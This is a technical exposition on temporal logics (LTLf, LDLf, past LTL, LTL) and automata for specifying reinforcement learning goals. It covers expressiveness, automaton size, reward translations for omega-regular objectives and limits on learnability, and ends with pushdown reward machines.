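LTLf describes exactly the goals that first-order logic can describe when its variables stand for steps. A first-order formula can compare steps (x < y), test for an event at a step, and use "for some step" (∃) and "for every step" (∀). The bridge goal becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z (wood(x) ∧ iron(y) ∧ factory(z) ∧ x ≤ z ∧ y ≤ z).

Translating LTLf into this logic is easy. For example, φ U ψ at step x becomes "for some y ≥ x, ψ(y), and for every z with x ≤ z < y, φ(z)". Proving that the reverse translation always exists is much harder, because a first-order formula can refer to many steps at once, while an LTLf formula is evaluated at one step at a time.

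These goals are also the star-free languages. A star-free expression describes a set of runs using single letters, union, concatenation and complement, but not the star operator of regular expressions, which repeats a pattern any number of times. It can still describe infinite sets, since the complement of the empty set is the set of all runs, written Σ*. The goal "always avoid zombies" is then the complement of Σ* zombie Σ*.

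Automata give another way to identify the same class. A counter in a deterministic automaton is a ring of two or more different states, together with a single string u that moves the automaton from each state to the next. A regular language is star-free if and only if its smallest deterministic automaton has no counter. The test has to use the smallest automaton because a larger one can have a counter even when the language is star-free. For example, an automaton that switches between two accepting states at every step has a counter, but it accepts every run, and one state would be enough for that.

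*Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) summarises the history of the equivalence, which took fifteen years and several proofs to establish. In 1965, Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed that star-free languages are exactly those recognised by counter-free automata. Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 thesis that temporal logic with both past and future operators matches first-order logic. Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert connected the two lines of work in 1971 by showing that counter-free automata recognise exactly the languages definable in first-order logic. In 1980, Dov Gabbay, Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi showed that future operators alone are enough for Kamp's theorem. They worked with infinite runs, but their result also holds for finite ones.

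### An event at every second step

Suppose a robot must check a gauge at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may check it or not at the steps between. If p stands for a check, an automaton needs three states:

| State | p holds | p does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Odd | Failed |
| Odd | Even | Even |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

The automaton starts in Even and accepts in Even and Odd. None of the three states is redundant: one further step without p ruins a run in Even but not a run in Odd, and nothing can rescue a run in Failed. The letter p alone drives the automaton round a ring of two states:

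Even —p→ Odd —p→ Even.

That ring is a counter, so the goal is regular but not star-free, and no LTLf formula expresses it.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, gave a direct proof that does not need automata. The version here uses finite runs; his runs continue with p for ever, but the argument is the same. Take the runs in which p holds for i steps and then fails once, at the final step. The failure falls on step i, so the run meets the goal when i is odd and misses it when i is even. Wolper showed that any formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all such runs with i > n. The proof builds up the formula from its parts:

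- The event p is true at step 0 of all these runs.
- If φ and ψ each have a constant truth value on these runs, so do ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- For Xφ, the part φ contains at most n − 1 next operators. Moving on one step leaves i − 1 steps with p, which is still more than n − 1, so φ has a constant value there.
- φ U ψ is true at a step if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next step. As long as more than n steps with p remain, φ and ψ each keep the same value. Working backwards from the step where n + 1 remain, φ U ψ then gets the same value at every earlier step.

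A formula with five next operators therefore either accepts both the run with six p's and the run with seven or rejects both, but only the run with seven meets the goal. With more next operators, the same problem occurs on longer runs.

Attempts to write the goal as a formula tend to be too strict. Wolper considers p ∧ G(p → X¬p) ∧ G(¬p → Xp), although on finite runs the weak next N would have to replace X. This formula forces p to be false at the odd steps, so a robot that checks the gauge at every step would fail, even though it does everything the goal requires. The formula p ∧ G(p → NNp) is also too strict, because a single extra check at step 1 obliges the robot to check at every odd step from then on.

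### Why star-free languages cannot count modulo two

An automaton with k states that reads the same string u repeatedly must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it cycles. In a counter-free automaton, that cycle can contain only one state, so after at most k copies of u, further copies change nothing. With enough states, the automaton can distinguish three visits from four, but it cannot distinguish odd numbers of visits from even ones once the numbers are large enough.

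Star-free expressions have the same limit. A language has threshold t if, whenever a run contains t or more copies of any u in a row, adding one more copy to the row doesn't change whether the run belongs to the language. A language whose only run is a single letter has threshold 2. Union, complement and concatenation all preserve the existence of a threshold. For concatenation, suppose K has threshold k and L has threshold l. Take a run with at least k + l + 1 copies of u in a row, and cut it anywhere into a part for K and a part for L. Either at least k whole copies lie before the cut or at least l whole copies lie after it, so adding a copy to that part doesn't change whether the part belongs to its language. Removing a copy from a longer row works the same way.

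An expression that uses the star operator need not have a threshold. For example, (uu)* matches every even-length string of u's and no odd-length one.

Strict alternation looks as if it should also require this kind of counting. Suppose that exactly one of the events a and b holds at each step, and a successful run is ab, abab, ababab and so on. Every such run has even length. But the automaton does not need to count the steps, because each letter shows whether the next should be a or b. The LTLf formula is

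a ∧ G(a → Xb) ∧ G(b → Na).

The formula requires that the run start with a, that every a be followed immediately by b, and that every b except a final one be followed immediately by a. A star-free expression can define the same goal as the set of nonempty runs that do not start with b, do not end with a, and never contain aa or bb.

The automaton has one state where a must come next, one where b must come next, and a failed state. A counter would need a string that swaps the two working states. No string can do this, because its first letter sends one of them to the failed state. Alternation remains star-free if neutral steps can occur between the a's and b's, so LTLf can express a patrol that alternates between two rooms.

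De Giacomo and Vardi list an "alternating sequence" among the goals beyond LTLf, but they allow its two conditions to overlap. If a and b can both hold at one step, repeating the letter {a, b} moves the automaton back and forth between its working states, which creates a counter. Whether alternation is star-free therefore depends on whether a and b can hold at the same step.

### Recovering the missing regular goals

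Regular expressions describe the gauge goal easily. The expression (p; true)* matches pairs of steps in which p holds at the first and anything may happen at the second, and an optional final p covers runs of odd length. But regular expressions have no direct way to write "not" and "and", so combining requirements is awkward. Adding complement and intersection would fix this, but reasoning would then take far more computation. Even deciding whether a star-free expression matches at least one run can take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

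Monadic second-order logic, which adds variables for sets of steps to first-order logic, can express the same goals. For the gauge, it is enough to require that some set contains step 0 and exactly one of any two neighbouring steps, and includes only steps at which p holds. Such a set must consist of the even steps. Around 1960, J. Richard Büchi, Calvin Elgot and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that this logic describes exactly the regular languages.

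Wolper solved this by turning Type 3 grammars into temporal operators. The grammar for the gauge has two rules, V₀ → v₁V₁ and V₁ → v₂V₀. The operator it defines requires one formula at the steps marked v₁ and another at those marked v₂. Substituting p for v₁ and "true" for v₂ gives the goal on infinite runs. On finite runs, two further rules, V₀ → v₁ and V₁ → v₂, let the run end.

LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite runs, places regular expressions inside formulas. ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a step if some stretch of the run beginning there matches the expression ρ and φ is true where the stretch ends. [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at the end of every such stretch. The gauge goal becomes

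[(true; true)*](p ∨ end),

where "end" is true once the whole run has gone by. After any even number of steps, then, either p holds or the run is over. Any regular expression ρ can become an LDLf formula by writing ⟨ρ⟩end. (De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper has "last" in place of "end", which stops one step too early under its own definitions; later papers correct this.) LDLf therefore expresses every regular language, while still offering "and" and "not". LTL-RE, another logic that mixes temporal operators with regular expressions, has the same expressive power, and Camacho and colleagues consider its syntax friendlier.

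### From formula to deterministic automaton

A reward machine must respond at every step without making nondeterministic choices, so it needs a deterministic automaton. The usual translation of an LTLf or LDLf formula into such an automaton has three stages.

The translator first turns the formula into an alternating automaton with about one state for each part of the formula. Each state represents an obligation. When the automaton reads a step, it replaces each current obligation with obligations for the rest of the run. For instance, φ U ψ requires either ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ at the next step. The automaton handles "or" by choosing one option and "and" by splitting into copies that must all succeed.

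The translator then turns this into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Each state is a set of obligations that must all be met, so with n obligations the automaton can have up to 2ⁿ states.

Finally, the translator converts the nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one. Each state of the deterministic automaton is the set of all states that the nondeterministic one could be in after the input read so far. There are up to 2^(2ⁿ) of these sets, which is why the bound is doubly exponential.

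An order-picking task shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a robot scans parcels, each with a code of n binary digits. At the end, an order arrives with one code, and the run succeeds if the robot has scanned a parcel with that code. After each scan or order event, the next n steps give the digits, and the event "one" holds when the digit is 1. The formula is F(scan ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ), where Mᵢ requires the i-th digits of the parcel and the order to match:

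Mᵢ = (Xⁱ one ∧ F(order ∧ Xⁱ one)) ∨ (Xⁱ ¬one ∧ F(order ∧ Xⁱ ¬one)).

Xⁱ means i next operators in a row. With five digits, the formula contains 60 next operators.

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which parcel the order will name, remember only that parcel's code, and compare it with the order when it arrives. For five digits, it needs fewer than 200 states. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it must remember which of the 2ⁿ possible codes the robot has scanned. If two histories differ by even one code, an order for that code achieves the goal after one history but not the other, so by the Myhill–Nerode argument they need different states. The deterministic automaton therefore needs at least one state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes, or about 4.3 billion states for five digits.

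Most short formulas do not behave like this. The smallest automata for the bridge, shelter and zombie goals have five, two and two states. The bridge automaton has one state each for having neither material, only wood, only iron, both materials, and having finished. Programs that translate formulas into automata include Spot, Lydia and LTLf2DFA, which has an online interface. However, Alechina and Logan warn that in the worst case the product process is also doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

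### Formulas about the past

The past version of LTL replaces next and until by yesterday (Y) and since (S), and eventually and always by once (O) and historically (H). Yφ means that φ was true one step ago, and φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after it. A run satisfies such a formula if the formula is true at its last step. Bacchus and colleagues' reward formulas are of this kind. For a coffee delivery that earns its reward only once, one can write

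office ∧ O coffee ∧ ¬YO(office ∧ O coffee).

The robot is in the office, has been to the coffee machine, and has not completed a delivery before.

De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), prove that a past formula of length n has a deterministic automaton of at most single exponential size, 2^O(n). Camacho and colleagues state that past formulas, like LTLf formulas, need a doubly exponential translation in the worst case. Their upper bound is valid but one exponential too high.

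This is because the truth of a past formula never depends on steps the automaton has not read. At each step, φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. An automaton can therefore update the truth value of every part of the formula at each step, and it needs only a starting state and one state for each combination of these values. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the bound differently. They replace each past operator with its future counterpart, which gives a formula for the same runs in reverse. They then use a 1981 result that a deterministic automaton for the reverse of an alternating automaton's language needs at most exponentially many states, rather than doubly exponentially many.

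A single exponential blow-up is unavoidable in general. The reward "P held n steps ago" can be written as n yesterday operators followed by P, so the formula's length grows linearly with n, but the same reward needed 2ⁿ labels in Bacchus and colleagues' method.

Past LTL has the same expressive power as LTLf, because reversing the order of steps turns one first-order formula into another. It therefore cannot express the gauge goal either. A designer also cannot get the smaller automaton by translating an LTLf formula into past LTL, since the best known translation can make the formula triply exponentially longer. In the parcel example, a past formula must be at least exponentially long in n, or its automaton would have fewer than the 2^(2ⁿ) states the goal requires. The automaton is smaller only for goals that have a short description in terms of the past. One example from De Giacomo and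 colleagues is the rule that every bus ride needs a new ticket, H(bus → Y(¬bus S ticket)).

### Writing goals in the gap

A household robot's goal can be regular but not star-free. If a light with a single push-button is off at the start and the only event is "button pressed", then "leave the light off" means "press the button an even number of times". No LTLf formula expresses this goal, although a two-state automaton recognizes it. Tasks such as "inspect every third parcel" and "water the plants every second day" raise the same difficulty. By contrast, "press the button at least three times", "press it exactly four times" and "press it only after checking the lamp" all have LTLf formulas.

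A designer can often avoid the problem by choosing better events. If the labelling function outputs whether the light is on, the goal is F(last ∧ ¬light). For the gauge, an event "even step" reduces the goal to G(even → p). This moves the counting into the labelling function, which must then store whether the last step was even or odd.

In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi put the memory in a separate automaton that acts as a clock. The formula applies only to the steps at which the clock ticks, so with a clock that ticks on even steps, the gauge goal is Gp. Software can combine the clock and a reward machine into one machine in polynomial time. They also prove that any LTLf clock combined with an LTLf goal can be replaced by a single LTLf formula. No LTLf formula expresses the gauge goal, so the even-step clock must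 come from an automaton or a stronger logic such as LDLf.

Limiting the length of runs also closes the gap in expressive power but, as with the finite corridors, makes the description longer. If no run lasts more than 1,000 steps, the formula p ∧ NN(p ∧ NN(p ∧ …)), with 500 copies of p, expresses the gauge goal exactly. The designer would do better to write the regular expression or draw the three-state machine.

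## Goals about infinite runs

A patrol robot's goal may be to keep visiting rooms A and B forever. No finite run settles whether it succeeds, because the robot may still start or stop patrolling afterwards. Such a goal is therefore a set of infinite runs, those in which the robot visits both rooms infinitely often.

LTL, the original linear temporal logic, has the same operators as LTLf but applies them to infinite runs. Every step of an infinite run has a next step, so the weak and ordinary next operators mean the same thing. GFa, which on a finite run means only that a holds at the last step, means on an infinite run that a holds infinitely often. If a stands for "in room A" and b for "in room B", the patrol goal is GFa ∧ GFb.

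### Automata that never stop reading

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a run when the run ends, so infinite runs need a different test. J. Richard Büchi introduced one in the early 1960s. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton, possibly nondeterministic, with accepting moves instead of accepting states. It accepts an infinite run if it can read the run in a way that uses accepting moves infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines acceptance this way. Other writers mark states as accepting instead, which can require an extra state but covers the same goals.

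If the two rooms do not overlap, the patrol goal needs two states:

| State | In A | In B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking A | Seeking B | Seeking A | Seeking A |
| Seeking B | Seeking B | Seeking A (accepting) | Seeking B |

The automaton makes the accepting move each time the robot completes a round. If the robot visits both rooms infinitely often, the automaton never stays in either state forever, so it makes the accepting move infinitely often. Conversely, if it makes that move infinitely often, the robot visits both rooms infinitely often, because every round includes a visit to each room.

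A set of infinite runs is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs in it. Omega-regular sets are the infinite-run counterpart of Type 3 languages, because their recognisers also have finitely many states and no other memory. But a grammar derives each string in finitely many steps, so languages of all four of Chomsky's types contain only finite strings. Omega-regular sets and LTL goals are therefore strictly outside the hierarchy, although people often call LTL goals regular as a shorthand.

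LTL expresses exactly the star-free omega-regular goals, just as LTLf expresses exactly the star-free regular goals. LTL still cannot express the goal of checking the gauge at every even step, although a Büchi automaton can. Omega-regular languages thus strictly generalise LTL, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes.

### Why the automaton may have to guess

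Every nondeterministic automaton on finite runs has a deterministic equivalent, but some nondeterministic Büchi automata have no deterministic Büchi equivalent. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy FGa, "from some point on, stay in A for ever". While the robot stays in A, the automaton must eventually make an accepting move, because a run that stays in A from then on satisfies the goal. The robot can then leave A for one step, return until the automaton makes another accepting move, and repeat this for ever. The automaton accepts this run because it makes infinitely many accepting moves, but the run violates FGa because the robot leaves A infinitely often.

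A nondeterministic automaton for FGa can wait in one state, guess that the robot will stay in A from then on, and switch to a second state that allows only steps in A. Guesses are hard for an agent's policy in general, because a good guess may depend on events that have not happened yet. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict guessing to an initial part that has no accepting moves. All accepting moves are in a final part, which the automaton never leaves once it enters and where it never guesses. Every omega-regular goal has an automaton of this kind, and the one for FGa is an example.

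The older alternative is the deterministic Rabin automaton, which involves no guessing but has a more complicated acceptance test. The test uses a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of moves. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, the run uses the moves in Bᵢ only finitely often and some move in Gᵢ infinitely often.

### When a run can be judged

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal goals in 1987 on a scale that has nothing to do with memory. Let L be a set of finite runs, and think of membership in L as the verdict "good so far" on an opening, or prefix, of an infinite run. Goals differ in how many prefixes must earn that verdict. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, list seven classes:

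| Class | A run succeeds if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps pass a test, for some fixed H | start with two steps in A: a ∧ Xa |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in L | reach A: Fa |
| Safety | every prefix is in L | never leave A: Ga |
| Obligation | it meets a logical combination of guarantee and safety goals | reach A and never enter C: Fa ∧ G¬c |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are in L | keep returning to A: GFa |
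| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in L | settle in A: FGa |
| Reactivity | it meets a logical combination of recurrence and persistence goals | keep returning to A and at some point give up C: GFa ∧ FG¬c |

An observer can confirm "reach A" as soon as the robot arrives but can never refute it, while one step outside A is enough to refute "never leave A", which the observer can never confirm. No prefix confirms or refutes the patrol goal. That goal belongs to the recurrence class, with L as the set of prefixes that end by completing a round.

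The finitary goals are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety goals. For such a goal, an observer can eventually give a final verdict on every infinite run. The undecided prefixes form a tree, and each prefix has finitely many one-step extensions. If there were infinitely many undecided prefixes, the tree would contain an infinite branch, which would be a run on which the observer could never give a verdict. So there are finitely many, and the longest determines the deadline H.

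Verification research also uses the term liveness, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined in 1985. A goal is a liveness goal if every finite prefix can be extended to a run that achieves it. Fa, GFa, FGa and the patrol goal are all liveness goals, so liveness goals occur in several of the seven classes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every set of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety goal and a liveness goal. For example, "stay out of C until you reach A" splits into "do not enter C before A" and "reach A".

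A goal's class is a poor predictor of the memory it needs. Suppose the robot's pattern of being in or out of A during steps 11 to 20 must match its pattern during steps 1 to 10. An observer can judge this after 20 steps, so the goal is finitary, but any deterministic automaton for it needs at least 2¹⁰ states to store the pattern. GFa comes much later in the table but needs only one state, with an accepting move for every visit to A. "Never deliver more parcels than you have picked up" is a safety goal, but no finite automaton recognises it unless the number of parcels is limited. L can come from any level of Chomsky's hierarchy, and the goal's class depends only on how the goal uses L.

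### Where ordinary discounting goes wrong

The product process works as before, with a Büchi automaton's states in place of the reward machine's. The obvious reward, 1 for every accepting move and 0 otherwise with the usual discounting, favors frequent accepting moves, but the goal is only that they never stop.

Suppose a patrol robot must choose between two wings of a building and cannot switch afterwards. Each wing has its own rooms A and B. A round takes ten steps in the east wing and four in the west, but in the west wing there is a 30% chance that the door jams and traps the robot before its first round. The robot achieves the patrol goal with probability 1 in the east wing and 0.7 in the west wing.

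If a round takes n steps, a robot that patrols for ever earns γⁿ⁻¹ + γ²ⁿ⁻¹ + … = γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γⁿ), counting from the start of the first round. With γ = 0.9, the east wing is worth about 0.59 and the west wing 0.7 × 2.12, or about 1.48, so the robot learns to gamble on the door. Raising γ does not prevent this, because the west wing is worth at least 1.75 times as much for every discount factor below 1. The average reward per step is also higher in the west wing, at 0.175 compared with 0.1 in the east.

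Rabin automata cause a further problem. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), rewarding the moves in Gᵢ and penalising those in Bᵢ. Hahn and colleagues show that this can fail, using an example with four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are good, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. The robot can rest or move at random to a neighbouring cell, and its goal is to settle in either good cell without ever entering the forbidden one. It is certain to succeed if it moves once and then rests. However, each Rabin pair rewards only one of the good cells. A robot that lands in the other gets no reward for resting, so it moves again and risks entering the forbidden cell. If both directions are equally likely, it reaches the rewarded cell with probability 2/3 and the forbidden cell with probability 1/3.

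### From Büchi acceptance to reachability

The method of Hahn and colleagues replaces "infinitely often" by "eventually", in four steps:

1. Translate the goal into a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. Form the product process, and give the agent an extra action for each guess the automaton can make.
3. Add a final state t. After every accepting move, the process jumps to t with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before.
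4. Give a reward of 1 for reaching t and no other reward, so that the expected undiscounted reward is the probability of reaching t.

The guesses cause no trouble in the four-cell example because the robot can see which cell it has landed in before committing to it.

The probability that a run makes k accepting moves without reaching t is ζᵏ, which goes to 0 as k grows. A run with infinitely many accepting moves therefore reaches t with probability 1, however far apart those moves are. The robot reaches t with probability 1 in the east wing and 0.7 in the west wing, so it now correctly chooses the east wing.

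A run that makes some accepting moves and then fails can also reach t, which inflates the value of bad policies. Suppose the east wing is closed and the robot must choose between the west wing and a north wing, where it always completes 20 rounds and then falls through the floor, so its probability of patrolling for ever is 0. With ζ = 0.9, the robot reaches t in the north wing with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. This is higher than the west wing's 0.7, so the robot prefers the north wing. With ζ = 0.99, the north wing's probability drops to about 0.18, and the robot prefers the west wing again.

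In general, let f be the expected number of accepting moves a policy makes before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The policy's probability of reaching t is at least its true success probability and at most (1 − ζ)f higher. Let δ be the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best, and let f_max be the largest value of f. Then any ζ with (1 − ζ)f_max < δ gives an optimal policy. For the north and west wings, this bound requires ζ above 0.965, while the exact threshold is about 0.942. If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

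In practice, Q-learning can need a ζ closer to 1 than the theorem requires. One test problem in the same paper has two chains of states. The first has accepting moves all along it but ends in failure, while the second has accepting moves only at the end, where they recur for ever. The second chain is certain to succeed, so any ζ should work. Yet after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning could not distinguish the chains when ζ was small. It chose the second chain only once ζ was close enough to 1, and its estimate for the first chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

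Such a large ζ makes rewards rare. Even at ζ = 0.99, a successful robot completes 100 rounds on average, or 1,000 steps in the east wing, before its first reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) name this as the drawback of their earlier translation, since it forces training to use long episodes.

### Two discount factors

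In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a small reward at every accepting state. They also point out that Q-learning without discounting can settle on wrong values. If every entry in the Q-table starts at 1, each update copies a 1 from the next state, and no estimate ever falls.

Their scheme has two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others:

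- in an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and the return discounts everything later by γ_B;
- in any other state, the agent receives 0, and the return discounts everything later by γ.

Both factors approach 1, but γ must do so much faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. The value of every policy then tends to its probability of satisfying the goal. If the robot were always in an accepting state, it would earn (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. With n − 1 ordinary steps between accepting states, it earns

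(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹),

which stays close to 1 as long as γ discounts a whole round far less than γ_B discounts one accepting state.

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. These settings give the east wing a value of about 0.99 and the west wing about 0.70, close to the true probabilities. The north wing gets about 0.18, as it did with ζ = 0.99, because discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on expected reward as a 1% chance of stopping. Hahn and colleagues' 2020 method discounts only at the rewarded steps, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

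One of Bozkurt and colleagues' test tasks resembles the patrol. In a small grid world, a robot must check on a baby and return to its charger, again and again, while avoiding a danger zone. If the baby wakes up, the robot must notify an adult. The automaton has 47 states, and the product process has 940. Training used episodes of 1,000 steps, so no run was infinite. The learned policy still alternated between baby and charger as required and went to the adult when the baby woke.

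A good enough parameter provably exists for both translations, but the threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. In practice, the designer chooses a value close to 1 without knowing whether it is close enough.

### Translations that must work in every environment

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a translation can avoid this dependence. They call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward and the discount factor may depend on the states, the actions and the labelling function, but not on those probabilities.

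No such translation to discounted reward exists even for "reach the roof". Suppose a robot can take the stairs, which get it there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise end in a fatal fall, or wait for a lift, which never fails and comes with probability p at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice for this goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the stairs are worth 0.9 and waiting is worth p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.09, so the robot takes the stairs. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of waiting to 0.99. But if the lift comes with probability one in a million, waiting is worth only about 0.01 even with this higher γ, and the robot takes the stairs again.

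A more complex reward does not solve the problem. If the stairs are perfectly safe and the lift never comes, the reward must favour the stairs by some fixed margin. Making the stairs slightly risky barely reduces their value, and a slow enough lift is worth almost the same as one that never comes, because discounting makes everything after its arrival negligible. The reward therefore still favours the stairs. Alur and colleagues' proof does not rely on the machine having finite memory, so it also rules out bounded rewards that depend on the whole history, and they say that it adapts easily to safety goals.

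Average reward per step works better. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the roof, successful runs have a long-run average of 1 and all others have an average of 0, so the expected average is the probability of success. For a safety goal, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation.

Average reward cannot capture GFb if the reward machine reads only events and must work in every environment. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in room B. A robot that can guarantee a visit to B once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001 per step. If it can instead take a 90% chance of staying in B for ever, its expected average is 0.9, so it prefers that chance to certain success. Any other machine has the same weakness. It must give a higher average reward for always being in B than for never being there, by a margin that depends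 on the machine, but sufficiently rare visits yield almost the same average as no visits.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for one environment's particular states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that it can for all omega-regular goals, using average rewards and no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The counterexample does not apply to such a machine, because it can respond to states as well as events. For instance, it could give a reward for every step along a known circuit through B, even if the circuit takes 1,000 steps. However, the designer can no longer write one reward machine for a goal and reuse it in any building.

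### What finitely many samples can teach

A correct translation does not determine how long the agent must learn. The usual standard for this is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. For any ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. A single polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions must bound the number of samples the agent needs in every environment.

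Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. Their central example has two versions of an environment, which can be pictured as two buildings. In each, a robot faces two buttons. Pressing one opens the door to the goal room with probability p, and pressing the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. A press that opens neither has no effect. The buildings differ only in which button opens the door, and the robot does not know which building it is in.

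Always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1. However, any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because the robot eventually leaves either way and only the last button pressed matters. For ε below ½, a policy can therefore be near-optimal in only one of them. Until the robot has seen something open, it cannot tell them apart, and the chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one building it then fails at least half the time, so for δ below ½ it needs

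N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions stay the same, so no bound in terms of them can hold.

The argument extends to every LTL goal outside the finitary class, because suitable labels make success equivalent to reaching the goal room. For GFa, the label a holds in front of the buttons and in the goal room but not below the trapdoor. Some goals need chains of rooms instead of single rooms. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without travelling there. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety goals.

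Discounted reward avoids this problem because the difference between the buildings barely affects the value. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the right button is worth only about 0.0001, so a robot that picks the wrong one is still within any reasonable ε of the best value. Under an LTL goal, a difference that small can decide whether the robot succeeds. If a robot must stay dry for ever, it is certain to succeed in a room whose probability of flooding at each step is 0, but certain to fail if that probability is one in a billion.

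Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including the methods of Hahn and Bozkurt, on the two-button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, which supports the theorem. The algorithms eventually succeeded in each of these environments, but the agent has no way to determine when it has enough samples.

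### Ways round the limits

A guarantee is possible again if the designer knows more about the environment. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, 161 presses are enough to choose correctly in the two-button problem with 90% confidence. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that uses such a minimum probability, and another by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu that uses the time the environment takes to reach a steady state. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game with dice, but harder to justify for a robot whose designer knows least about its rarest faults.

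The designer can instead set a deadline. "Reach the roof within 1,000 steps" is finitary and therefore learnable. Alternatively, an algorithm can report how good its policy is without guaranteeing any particular accuracy. Pranav Ashok and colleagues did this in 2019 for guarantee goals, but the reported error can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy's quality.

Another option is to discount the logic itself. In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator applies only for a random time, with a fixed chance of expiring at every step. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, waiting for a lift that comes with probability 0.01 per step succeeds about half the time. The stairs succeed 90% of the time, so the robot takes them. Geometric LTL therefore favours speed, which is also why ordinary discounting led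 to the wrong policy. This is acceptable if the designer wants the robot on the roof soon, but that is a different goal from the original one. Yang and colleagues left open whether geometric LTL is learnable. They conjectured that the translations with ζ or two discount factors are PAC-learnable for any fixed parameter values, because discounted reward is PAC-learnable.

Average-reward translations preserve which policies are optimal. The impossibility result still applies, so at best the agent's policy improves towards the optimum, with no general bound on how many samples this takes. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* develops this approach for continuing tasks such as the patrol.

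Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and give no guidance on setting their most important parameters. His own method combines a limit-deterministic automaton with Q-learning and "counterfactual imagining", which resembles the counterfactual updates for reward machines. He proves that it is optimal and reports that it learns from fewer samples than earlier methods in three test environments, one of them an office world. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns the worst case over all environments, so one algorithm can still be much faster than another in a particular environment.

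## Goals that need a stack

Reward machines, LTLf and omega-regular automata all rely on recognisers with finitely many states, so none of them can express the goal that the robot return along its outward path in reverse if that path can be any length. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one stack to the reward machine so that it can reward such goals.

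### Retracing a path through a maze

Their running example is a robot that searches a maze for treasure and must then leave by undoing its moves in reverse order. The letters u, d, l and r stand for moves up, down, left and right, t for reaching the treasure and x for reaching the exit. A context-free grammar generates the successful runs:

S → Px

P → uPd, P → dPu, P → lPr, P → rPl, P → t

The rules pair each outward move with its opposite. A route with five moves out has the derivation

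S ⇒ Px ⇒ uPdx ⇒ uuPddx ⇒ uurPlddx ⇒ uuruPdlddx ⇒ uururPldlddx ⇒ uururtldlddx.

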